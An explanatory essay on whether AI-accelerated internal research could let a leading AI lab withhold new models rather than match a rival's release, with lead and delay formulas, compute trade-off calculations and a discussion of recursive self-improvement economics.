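# When faster internal research lets a leading AI lab stop matching rivals' public releases

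## The choice a leading lab faces when a rival releases a stronger model

Frontier AI labs train AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They earn money by selling access to their models and compete by releasing better ones every few months. They also use the models themselves to write code, run experiments and generate training data for the next model. If a new model makes a lab's own research faster, the lab might do better to keep it to itself for a while, even when a competitor has just released a model stronger than the lab's public ones.

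Take a lab, A, whose public model sells well. In September its rival B releases a model that writes software better than A's does, and A's customers start trying it. A has a newer model that finished training in August. A's engineers use it every day, and in A's own tests it beats B's new model too, but no customer can buy it. The difference in capability between a lab's best internal model and its best public one is its internal-public gap, and A has to decide how much of that gap to close. It has four options:

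- Full release: A puts the new model on general sale. This would be a matching release, meaning a public release that makes a lab's best public model at least as good as a rival's.
- Limited release: A gives selected outside partners access to the new model, and the general public goes without.
- Distilled release: A uses the new model's outputs to train a smaller, cheaper one, sells that, and keeps the stronger model inside. This matches B only if the small model is itself as good as B's.
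- Internal use only: A's staff and systems go on using the new model, and customers make do with the old one.

### Why labs usually match

Labs normally choose the first. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing to go public, and the timing fits a loop that commercial labs depend on. A strong release brings customers and revenue. Revenue, and the prospect of more, attracts money from investors and lenders, which buys the computing power ("compute") to train the next model.

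New releases drive usage and revenue, and Anthropic needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive, the company wrote in a draft prospectus described in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Models six months old or less bring in more than 80% of its current revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). (An S-1 is the US registration document for a share sale.) The 80% overstates the revenue Anthropic would lose by missing one release, because many customers would have stayed on the previous Claude, at least until a rival gave them a reason to leave. But many could leave easily because they have no long-term contract, and five customers supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September 2026, according to *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch).

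Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how much a lab's growth can slow when its models look weaker than a rival's. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Press reports put the third at $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, so quarterly growth fell from nearly 150% to 45%. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to models that compared badly with OpenAI's during those months. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, which would have slowed growth whatever its rivals released. One quarter of data cannot separate the two explanations. Even if weak models explain the whole slowdown, revenue still rose by about $5 billion that quarter. But Anthropic was releasing models throughout,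 so a lab that deliberately skipped a round of releases could fare worse.

The loop also runs with a delay. Anthropic links its recent sales per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. So skipping a release in September does not shrink A's compute in October, but it weakens A's position in bargaining for chips that will arrive a year or more later. Meanwhile, A must pay for what it has already ordered. The Indian Express reported that about 80% of Anthropic's commitments either cannot be cancelled or must be paid regardless of use.

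A lab can increase its effective compute through research as well as by buying chips. In a video for prospective shareholders, excerpted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown described "total effective compute" as physical capacity multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers find. If researchers find a fourfold gain, 25 units of compute will train a model that used to need 100. Brown was selling shares and did not say how quickly such gains arrive. If A did not respond to B, it would be betting that faster research could make up for the chips that lost revenue would have bought.

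### What withholding adds

A can sell its new model and also use it for research. Anthropic sells its programming tool Claude Code, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's account that its own security engineers trace faults about three times as fast with it. The report, on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, adds that researchers often start work with new models before the public release. This may have happened at OpenAI. Its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from around $150 in July 2026 to roughly $600 in late August, and Willison guesses that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the heavy research use began before the release, and selling Astra did not require OpenAI to stop it.

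Internal deployment is most usefully defined here as use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not customers can also use it. By this definition, A deploys its new model internally under all four options. The usual definitions are narrower. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately drops "exclusively", because the word excludes models that a lab both sells and uses for its most sensitive research.

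Withholding therefore does not itself create the speedup. The usual measure of the speedup is the research multiplier, which is how many times faster a lab makes algorithmic progress with AI help than without it. A gets most of that multiplier as soon as its staff can use the new model. The case for withholding has to rest on any additional gains, and there are three possible ones.

The most tangible is computing power. Serving compute is used to answer customers' requests, while research compute is used for training, experiments, data generation and AI research assistants. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of it went to serving paying customers. Free access took up to $640 million more, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. On those figures, if Anthropic had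 stopped serving everybody and moved that capacity to research, its research compute would have grown by about half. A would free far less, because it would still be serving customers of its old model. Anthropic also reports that demand exceeds its compute. In that situation, requests to the old model will tend to fill any capacity the new model does not use, unless the lab turns customers away. A newer model can even be cheaper to run. Anthropic attributes the 40% fall in cost per task between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 partly to better efficiency, so a lab that held back a model like that might need more serving compute for the same work.

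Withholding a model also keeps a research tool from competitors. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, ask why a lab would give rivals the tools that speed up its own research, and Stix and colleagues expect labs to restrict access for this reason. This matters less with B, which has just released a strong model and presumably uses it, or something better, in its own research. A's model would help B only if it were well ahead of what B already uses. Labs further back would gain more from it.

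A could also try to sell the model while making it less useful to competitors. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced hidden safeguards that would make the model less effective on requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. By that estimate, the restriction would have cost almost nothing in sales, far less than keeping Fable 5 off the market. But researchers were furious and Anthropic backed down, as Willison records. A lab that tries this again will probably have to do it openly, and rivals can then look for ways round it.

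The remaining gain from withholding a model is secrecy. Kwon and Casper observe that customers, testers and competitors study a public model, whereas a model kept inside the company produces no outside signals. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a lab disclosed a large shift of compute towards internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own AI-driven research. Keeping quiet avoids provoking them, but it also hides the lab's progress from its shareholders, who would need to see some of it before agreeing to wait.

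A has to weigh these gains against lost sales and lost market share. How fast customers would leave is uncertain. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months and argues that the cost of switching supplier lasts longer. If so, A's large customers might tolerate a few months in second place. However, PitchBook was making a case for Anthropic's staying power, and the short contracts make it easier for customers to leave.

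A would also lose feedback. Stix and colleagues note that public systems are more likely to go through several rounds of testing and benefit from a wide range of users, while a lab tends to discover an internal model's flaws when its own staff run into them. Undiscovered flaws matter if A plans to use this model to build its next one.

A lab can lose investors' confidence faster than it loses customers. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that in October 2026 some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances at an event. AI shares were falling broadly at the time, so the disclosure accounts for only part of the drop, and Anthropic had not withheld a release in response to a rival's. Still, a lab that deliberately let its sales fall would have to explain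 that to the same investors.

The two middle options each bring some of these gains and drawbacks. If A releases a distilled model, it keeps its strongest research tool to itself, earns revenue and uses less compute per request, but it gives up some secrecy because anyone can study the small model. A limited release brings in some money and some feedback from partners, but it doesn't improve A's standing with ordinary customers, who compare A's public model with B's.

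### Three ways a lab could be "freed"

The claim that faster research will free a leading lab from matching its rivals can mean quite different things.

One is that A no longer needs its best model to compete, because an older or smaller one already beats B's. A then loses no customers and doesn't need anyone to be patient. In September that would mean distilling the new model quickly and finding that the small version is good enough. Later it would take a large and lasting lead. A lead here is how far a lab's best internal model is ahead of a rival's, measured in months of progress at the speed before AI help. Faster research could provide such a lead. Toner and colleagues expect it to widen the gap between what companies have and what the public can use. Today's public leads are short. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google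 has kept market leadership for long. In the autumn thezvi thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model on sale, but expected its position to be safe only until OpenAI's next releases.

Or A could fall behind in public for some months, if it can afford to. That depends on its cash and contracts, not on any speedup, so a rich enough lab could sit out a round for any reason, including safety. The speedup determines only whether sitting out is worth the money. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June 2026, against contracts that could run to $807 billion over many years.

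The boldest possibility is that A expects a future gain so large that this year's revenue hardly matters. Stix and colleagues argue that income from selling access to models "may quickly pale" beside what a lab could gain by using them for its own research, particularly if the first lab to reach human-level AI takes most of the market. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has organised itself around this idea from the start. It plans only one product, a safe superintelligence, so it has no existing customers to lose.

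A lab with customers is in a more awkward position. By thezvi's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", the point at which AI systems build and train their own successors. Anthropic told investors that it will lose to rivals if it does not get there, and that it must keep releasing models. It evidently sees sales as the way to fund that goal, and a lab that gave them up early would need another source of money. Experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about the prospects for closing the loop, with some expecting rapid automation of AI research and others a plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter.

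Whether A could rationally leave B's release unanswered therefore depends on three conditions. First, the speedup has to be big enough that the extra research A gets by withholding is worth more than the sales it gives up, and A has to be able to use the advantage before B finds the same methods. Second, A needs compute self-sufficiency, meaning it can secure its next round of compute without revenue from its best model. Third, A's investors have to be willing to wait through months of weaker sales for results that A has chosen not to show the public.

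## How large the speedup must be

Whether A's extra research would be worth the lost sales is largely guesswork, but some of the comparison is arithmetic. The simple calculation below is an illustration, not a published result, and uses round numbers. It shows how long A could keep each new model to itself and still match B, and under what conditions A would gain research compute by turning customers away.

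### From research speed to total speed

The research multiplier comes from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. At a multiplier of 1.5, a lab makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it otherwise would in a week and a half. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to run, so it is much smaller than the speedup on a single task. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, supposes that AI makes a lab's coding about 100 times as fast. It puts the multiplier at only 5, because researchers still have to wait for results, discuss them and choose the next experiment. These figures rest largely on judgement, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced the forecast.

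Labs make progress by training on more compute each year as well as by improving their algorithms. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) multiplies the two gains, as Anthropic's Tom Brown does for "total effective compute", so their doublings add. Suppose a lab without AI help would get one doubling a year from compute and one from algorithms. If AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress, the lab gets one doubling from compute and three from algorithms, or four instead of two. Its total speed, meaning its overall rate of progress relative to its rate without AI help, is 2.

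AI 2027 puts algorithms at "about half" of current progress, as in this example. On that figure, a research multiplier of m gives a total speed s of

s = (1 + m) / 2

A research multiplier of 1.5 gives a total speed of only 1.25, because new chips keep arriving at the same rate. A multiplier of 3 gives 2, and a multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which AI 2027 rounds to about 5.

### How long A can hold a model back

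Call the progress a lab would make in a month without AI help one ordinary month. A starts L ordinary months ahead of B. If A's total speed is s₁ and B's is s₂, then after t calendar months A has advanced by s₁t and B by s₂t, so

lead after t months = L + (s₁ − s₂)t

Suppose B releases every model as soon as it finishes it, which is the hardest case for A. A can still match B with an older model. In d months A advances by s₁d, so a model that A finished d months ago is s₁d behind A's best. The old model is good enough as long as s₁d is no larger than the lead. The longest delay A can allow itself is therefore

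d = (L + (s₁ − s₂)t) / s₁

AI 2027 imagines its leading lab three to nine months ahead of the others. If A starts at the bottom of that range, three months ahead of B, and B has a research multiplier of 1.5, A's position after six months depends on A's own multiplier.

| A's research multiplier | A's total speed | A's lead after six months (ordinary months) | Longest delay that still matches B |
|---|---|---|---|
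| 1.5 | 1.25 | 3 | 2.4 months |
| 3 | 2 | 7.5 | 3.75 months |
| 10 | 5.5 | 28.5 | 5.2 months |

If A delays each release as long as it can, its public model matches B's, and the gap between its internal and public models equals its lead over B. With a multiplier of 10, that gap grows from 3 to about 28 ordinary months in half a year. Yet A can keep each model internal for only about five months, roughly twice as long as with a multiplier of 1.5.

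The delay grows so little because, however fast A's research becomes, A cannot finish the model it needs to match B before the speedup begins. In six months B advances by 7.5 ordinary months. A began 3 ahead, so it has to cover another 4.5 to build a model as good as B's newest. That takes A 3.6 months at a total speed of 1.25, and 25 days at 5.5. A can then withhold the model until B catches up. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI vastly better than the best human researchers would give a multiplier of 250. Even then the permitted delay after six months would be 5.96 months.

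The delay can keep growing as long as A stays faster than B. Each further month adds 1 − s₂/s₁ months to it, or about 11 days with a multiplier of 3 and about 23 days with a multiplier of 10.

In the early weeks the speedup has no effect on the delay. B needs 2.4 months to reach the point from which A started, and until then A can match B with a model it had before its research sped up. The formula is wrong in this period because it assumes A had always worked at its new speed. It is valid only when d is no larger than t. With a starting lead of nine months, the formula gives a delay after half a year of 6.75 months for a multiplier of 3 and 6.3 months for a multiplier of 10, wrongly implying that faster research shortens the delay. If A ran at 1.25 before the speedup, the correct answer is 7.2 months in both cases.

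Rearranged, the formula gives the total speed A needs in order to hold its models for a chosen time, s₁ = (s₂t − L) / (t − d). With the same starting lead and the same rival, A needs these research multipliers:

| Time since the speedup began | To hold models 3 months | To hold models 6 months | To hold models 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | impossible | impossible |
| 12 months | 1.7 | 3 | 7 |
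| 24 months | 1.6 | 2 | 2.6 |

A modest speedup is enough if A can keep it up for two years while B stays at 1.5. Even an enormous speedup does little over half a year, so a short burst of very fast research is unlikely to let a lab go long without releasing models.

In all these cases A still matches B's release, but with an older model. Suppose instead that A lets its public model fall three ordinary months behind B's. That adds 3/s₁ months to the delay, which is 2.4 months at a total speed of 1.25 but only 16 or 17 days at 5.5. A fast lab gains very little extra time by tolerating a given public deficit, because each month of delay contains so much progress.

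Suppose instead that A releases a small model distilled from its newest one, and that the small model is five ordinary months less capable. With a multiplier of 3, A's lead after six months is 7.5 ordinary months, so the small model still beats B's best by 2.5. With a multiplier of 1.5, the small model falls short by 2. The speedup therefore helps a lab that sells small copies of its best model more than the delay figures suggest. A could sell a small copy of its newest model at once, and customers would not care how long it had held the full-sized one.

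A wide gap between a lab's internal and public models may also affect how it eventually releases the stronger model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis of the release decision, compares giving a new model to everyone with giving it first to defenders against misuse, which leaves attackers one generation behind. It finds that the choice depends on the capability gap between the old and new models, not on the new model's overall capability. If that is right, a lab whose release jumps 28 months of ordinary progress faces a different decision from a lab whose release jumps three, even if their new models are equally strong.

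### Changing the assumptions

The results depend most on B's speed. If A and B have the same multiplier, the lead stays at three ordinary months and the permitted delay is L/s. That is 2.4 months when both multipliers are 1.5, 1.5 months when they are 3, and about half a month when they are 10. A therefore has less time when both labs speed up equally than when neither does, because B covers the same three ordinary months sooner.

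Economists' models of AI races give some support to this result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that race to build very advanced AI first while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. If every lab publishes its findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, and each slows to the pace the labs would have chosen together. In the model, the incentive to go faster than that depends entirely on labs keeping their gains to themselves. Real publication is slower and patchier than this case assumes.

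AI 2027 offers a check on the lead equation with unequal speeds. In August 2027 of the scenario, the fictional leading lab has a multiplier of 25 and its Chinese rival has 10. These give total speeds of 13 and 5.5, so the rival moves at 42% of the leader's pace, close to the "half" that the scenario states. The rival is then two calendar months behind, so d, the time since the leader had what the rival has now, is two months. At constant speeds the lag would grow to just over three months by October, but the scenario still has it at two. Rounding may explain the difference, or the rival may be keeping up better than its multiplier implies. Either way, a leader with a research multiplier of 25 is only months ahead.

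An estimate of real leads implies a smaller but still useful gap in speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's judgement that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. These figures imply that the leader moves 1.5 to 3 times as fast as the rival. At that ratio, the permitted delay would lengthen by between a third and two thirds of a month every month. But the estimate compares countries, so it may not hold between labs, whose closest competitors are often in the same city.

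The share of progress that comes from algorithms affects the permitted delay much less than B's speed does. Call the share a, so that total speed becomes 1 − a + am. If a is 30% instead of half, the permitted delay after six months is 3.6 months with a multiplier of 3 and 4.9 with a multiplier of 10. If a is 70%, the delays are 3.9 and 5.3 months. A higher share speeds up both A and B, and the two effects largely cancel in the delay. They do not cancel in the internal-public gap, which with a multiplier of 10 is 18 ordinary months at the lower share and 39 at the higher one. This gap matters to a lab that cares how far ahead its internal research tools are, but it mostly doesn't matter for sales.

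A's estimate of its own lead will be rough, since it can test B's public models but not B's internal ones. If the true lead at the start was one month instead of three, the permitted delay after six months falls from 2.4 months to 0.8 when A has a multiplier of 1.5, from 3.75 to 2.75 with a multiplier of 3, and from 5.2 to 4.8 with a multiplier of 10. The error shrinks because A divides it by its own speed, so a mistake about the starting lead matters less for a faster lab. A mistake about B's current speed has a larger effect. Suppose A has a multiplier of 3 and believes that B has 1.5, when B also has 3. A thinks it can wait 3.75 months but can wait only 1.5.

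B might also hold back its own releases. If B keeps each model for two months before selling it, A's permitted delay with a multiplier of 3 rises from 3.75 to 5 months. This makes withholding easier for every lab, but it also makes the permitted delay harder to judge. When B's public models improve slowly, A cannot tell whether B's research is slow or B is holding models back.

The calculations so far assume that both labs keep a constant speed, but diminishing returns may slow a speedup and feedback may strengthen it. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), algorithmic progress with a fixed research workforce accelerates on its own only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new discoveries by more than 1%. Historical estimates suggest that this does not happen without additional feedback loops. Even a temporary speedup can extend A's lead after it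 ends. If A has a multiplier of 3 for three months and then drops back to 1.5, its lead settles at 5.25 ordinary months and its permitted delay rises from 2.4 to 4.2 calendar months. A keeps that gain as long as B has no temporary speedup of its own.

Finally, labs release models in discrete steps. If A finishes a new model every three months, a permitted delay of 3.75 months lets it hold back its latest model and sell the previous one, but it cannot hold back two. A permitted delay of 5.2 months, with a research multiplier of 10, still lets it hold back only one.

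### Trading customers for research compute

Holding models back frees little compute, so A has to serve fewer people to get much more for research. Suppose that A's total compute is 1, and that serving customers takes a share f and research takes the rest. If A ends service, its research compute rises from 1 − f to 1. Later, because A has less revenue to buy compute, its total is smaller by a share c than it would have been. Research then has 1 − c, compared with 1 − f if A had kept serving customers. A has more research compute only while c is smaller than f.

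This holds whatever the returns to compute are. Doubling research compute may double the pace of research or barely change it, but more compute never slows research, so comparing c with f is enough to show which choice gives faster research. The returns determine only how much faster that choice is.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, supposes that a leading lab uses 28% of its compute to serve customers in 2026. If the lab stopped serving them, its research compute would rise from 72 to 100 units, or by 39%. If lost revenue later cut its total compute by 20%, it would have 80 units for research, still more than 72. A 40% cut would leave it with 60. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research speed grows with the square root of research compute. On that assumption, the lab would do research 18% faster at first, and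 9% slower after the 40% cut, than if it had kept its customers.

Estimates of f vary a lot. In Gan's model of a single lab, customers get 45% of compute, research 50% and safety work 5%. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which training takes 90% of compute in 2024 and 70% in 2028. That leaves at most 10% and 30% for customers.

Dean expects the share to fall as AI research speeds up, from 28% in 2026 to 20% in early 2027 and 13% at the end of 2027, while the share for research experiments rises from 6% to 35%. He attributes this partly to labs delaying frontier releases once the models are valuable for internal research. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. If it is roughly right, a lab has least to gain from ending service when its research is fastest, because it has already moved most of its service compute to other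 uses. At 13%, ending service would leave the lab worse off if it lost even a seventh of its future compute as a result.

The loss, c, is p times q, where p is the share of the next round of compute that A pays for out of revenue and q is the share of its revenue that A loses. A lab that ends all service loses all its revenue, so it needs p to be below f. With f at 28%, investors would have to pay for more than 72% of its future compute without seeing any sales.

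Dean projects that the leading lab will take in $45 billion in revenue in 2026 and spend $40 billion on compute. If 28% of that compute serves customers, each dollar spent on serving them brings in about four dollars. Some of that revenue pays for staff and other costs, but the lab would still give up several dollars of future compute for every dollar of compute it takes away from serving customers today.

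The same rule applies to partial withholding, but the amounts differ. Suppose A keeps its best model inside and continues selling the old one, which frees a quarter of its serving compute, or 7% of its total compute when f is 28%. If revenue pays for half of A's next round of compute, A breaks even when it loses 14% of its revenue. If revenue pays for all of it, A breaks even at a 7% loss. If extra requests to the old model fill the freed capacity, any lost sale leaves A with less research compute. Because sales also attract investors and lenders, p is probably higher in practice than the share of compute that revenue pays for directly.

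Freed compute may be less useful than its quantity suggests. In a filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or to customers, but warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure might suit it badly if its needs changed.

### Why the speedup still matters

The comparison of c with f does not depend on the research multiplier, so a lab with a multiplier of 10 has the same break-even point as a lab with no AI help. The multiplier does affect the size of the prize and how long the lab needs to reach it.

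Assuming square-root returns, the lab that ends service and gains 39% more research compute makes algorithmic progress 18% faster. Over a year, that adds 1.6 ordinary months of total progress with a multiplier of 1.5, 3.2 with a multiplier of 3, and 10.7 with a multiplier of 10. The lost sales are the same in all three cases. At Anthropic's reported sales for the third quarter of 2026, a run rate of about $67 billion a year, a lab that gave up all its customers would lose about $42 billion in sales for each extra ordinary month with a multiplier of 1.5, $21 billion with a multiplier of 3, and $6 billion with a multiplier of 10. No one knows what an ordinary month is worth, but its cost falls sevenfold across this range.

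A also gets the freed compute immediately, while the loss of compute comes a year or more later, provided A can still pay for the chips it has on order. If A reaches its goal before the shortage begins, the shortage does not matter.

In Gan's model of a single lab, the lab starts with an AI that can automate software engineering and needs 18 months at full speed to build one that outperforms top human experts. Its compute doubles every six months, regardless of what its customers do. If the lab halves the share of its compute spent on research, it arrives 4.1 months late, compared with 7.5 months if its compute did not grow. Growth shortens the delay because a slower lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages. Followers benefit from the same growth. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates that a lab starting a year late could repeat the leader's path with an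 eighth of its own compute, whereas the leader needed half of its own. The follower could therefore keep serving customers.

Gan caps the lab's research share at half of its compute, but the same equations cover a lab that ends service and raises that share from 50% to 95%. The arrival times below come from applying the equations to that case, with three assumptions about what happens to the lab's compute once its revenue is gone. On the slower path, a lab that kept its customers would need 36 months, the longest takeoff period Gan tests.

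| Compute after the lab ends service | Arrival on an 18-month path | Arrival on a 36-month path |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every six months | 14.6 months | 31 months |
| Grows for 12 more months, then stays flat | 14.8 months | 47 months |
| Stays flat from the start | 23 months | 88 months |

If a lab's suppliers keep delivering for a year, dropping its customers lets it finish more than three months sooner on the short path but makes it finish 11 months later on the long path. Dropping customers speeds the lab up only if it could finish within about 27 months while keeping them. If its suppliers stop delivering immediately, dropping customers makes it finish later on either path.

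These results make two extreme assumptions, which err in opposite directions: a lab that loses its revenue buys no more compute, and it gives up every customer. Such a lab would probably still buy some compute, which would move the break-even beyond 27 months. But few labs would give up every customer, and a lab that gave up only some would free less compute and gain less time. The calculation also needs a finish line, a point after which falling behind in compute no longer hurts. Without one, a lab whose compute stays flat while its rivals' keeps doubling will eventually lose any head start.

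Gan's race model has such a finish line. Each lab chooses how much compute to give to research, and the earlier it arrives relative to its rivals, the better its chance of a large commercial prize. Serving customers adds nothing to a lab's payoff, so only the risk of catastrophe limits how much compute it gives to research. The model therefore can't be used to check the comparison of c with f, because it leaves out the loop from sales to compute.

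In the race model, Gan sets the strength of competition so that labs choose to put 50% of their compute into research. For them to choose this, the prize for getting ahead has to supply more than 90% of the pressure to hurry. The rest comes from impatience and from each lab bearing only part of the risk. The 50% is an assumption, so these figures don't measure how real labs behave. Each lab in the model also has a stronger reason to race when there are more labs.

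## Whether the speedup lasts and whether rivals get it too

The analysis so far has mostly treated A's research multiplier as constant. In practice, a new model might triple the pace of A's research just once, or it might also help A build a better model, which speeds up the research again. In the second case the speedup compounds, which gives A a much stronger reason to wait.

With a research multiplier of 3, the lab that ends all service and makes algorithmic progress 18% faster as a result gains about 0.27 ordinary months of progress for every month without customers. If the speedup is a one-off, the multiplier stays at 3 and the gain is still 0.27 a month after a year, when lost sales are starting to reduce the lab's compute. If the multiplier doubles every six months, the monthly gain is 0.54 after six months and 1.08 after a year. As the lead equation shows, a one-off speedup still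 widens A's lead for as long as B lacks it, but the monthly gain from waiting doesn't grow.

Compounding has less effect on how long A can hold back a model. If B goes through the same acceleration three months behind A, A can hold back each model for three months, however steep the acceleration is. But A makes more progress in those three months as compounding continues, which strengthens both the case for a distilled release and the case for releasing nothing.

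### What makes research compound

AI research uses people's labour, computing power for experiments and, increasingly, AI assistants. Economists often combine such inputs into one quantity, research effort, and relate it to progress with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors apply the model to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In its simplest form,

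rate of improvement = R^λ × Q^(1 − β)

Algorithmic efficiency, Q, doubles when a lab can train an equally good model with half the compute. Its percentage growth rate is R^λ / Q^β, where R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if doubling the effort less than doubles the results, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As Q rises, the same effort produces slower growth. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing at a steady pace.

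AI might break this pattern, because better algorithms produce better AI, which adds to R. Suppose that a 1% rise in Q raises research effort by k%. Growth then accelerates with no extra staff or chips when

(λ / β) × k > 1

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and A's first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If the better models from each doubling multiply A's research effort by 1.5, k is about 0.58, and the next two doublings take eight months and nearly eleven months. If they multiply it by 2.5, k is about 1.32, and the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months. In theory, A would then complete infinitely many doublings within 30 months. The doubling time stays constant if research effort doubles with each doubling of efficiency.

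A lab that falls short of this can still speed up by hiring people and buying chips. The paper uses Epoch AI's estimates that frontier labs' staff grows two- to threefold a year and the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. But A has to keep paying for staff and chips, so a speedup that cannot sustain itself leaves A dependent on the revenue or investors it hoped to do without.

Cunningham and colleagues also add a money loop, in which revenue pays for compute and data. Its strength adds to that of the research loop, so the two together can pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration when neither would alone. A lab that withholds its best model strengthens the research loop slightly but weakens the money loop, so it could end up further from that threshold than if it had kept selling its best models.

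### How close the labs are

The paper estimates that the return to research, λ / β, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In past models, doubling training compute went with a gain of about 4.5 points, and the paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. Under these estimates, research sustains its own acceleration if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

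Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. Over a longer period, the gain per point looks smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when estimates of AI's effect on engineers' productivity were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since put their own speedup at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a true fourfold gain over those 16 points would be only 9% a point, and meeting the condition would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

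The paper concludes that the loops are not yet strong enough, but that conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold a year, not threefold. Using his figure in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which a 9% gain would exceed. If the staff's real speedup was only twofold, the gain was about 4% a point, below even the lower threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

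An average over more than a year can also hide a recent rise. The authors expect the effect of each extra point to keep increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 uses a cruder test and reports that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. A lab deciding whether to withhold a model would know its own spending and results, so it could estimate the speedup much better than outsiders can.

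A temporary burst could still look like a lasting speedup. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, but no further improvement to it can bring the cut above 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call these bursts "growth spurts" and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run. If they are right, some of the earliest gains would reduce the cost of serving customers and weaken A's reason to stop serving them.

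AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at the work customers pay for. The paper treats this narrow acceleration as more likely in the near term than a broad one. A might then be far ahead of B in research tools but have no product that matches B's new model.

### Whether compute holds the speedup back

Much of the disagreement is about what happens when a lab has plenty of AI labour but no more compute for experiments. Research keeps speeding up if AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder about each one, but if every idea needs a large test run, they end up waiting for chips, much as human researchers do.

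Suppose labour and compute matter equally at first, and a lab multiplies its labour while its compute stays the same. The research speedup depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labour | Research output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
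| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 (labour replaces compute well) | 4.3 times | 30 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, more AI labour can at most double the lab's output, so the speedup is a one-off unless the lab gets more chips. If the elasticity is 2, more AI labour can raise output without limit. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote, describes their results as inconclusive.

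People who expect compute to be the bottleneck can cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A lab that uses so much of its compute for experiments probably finds them hard to replace.

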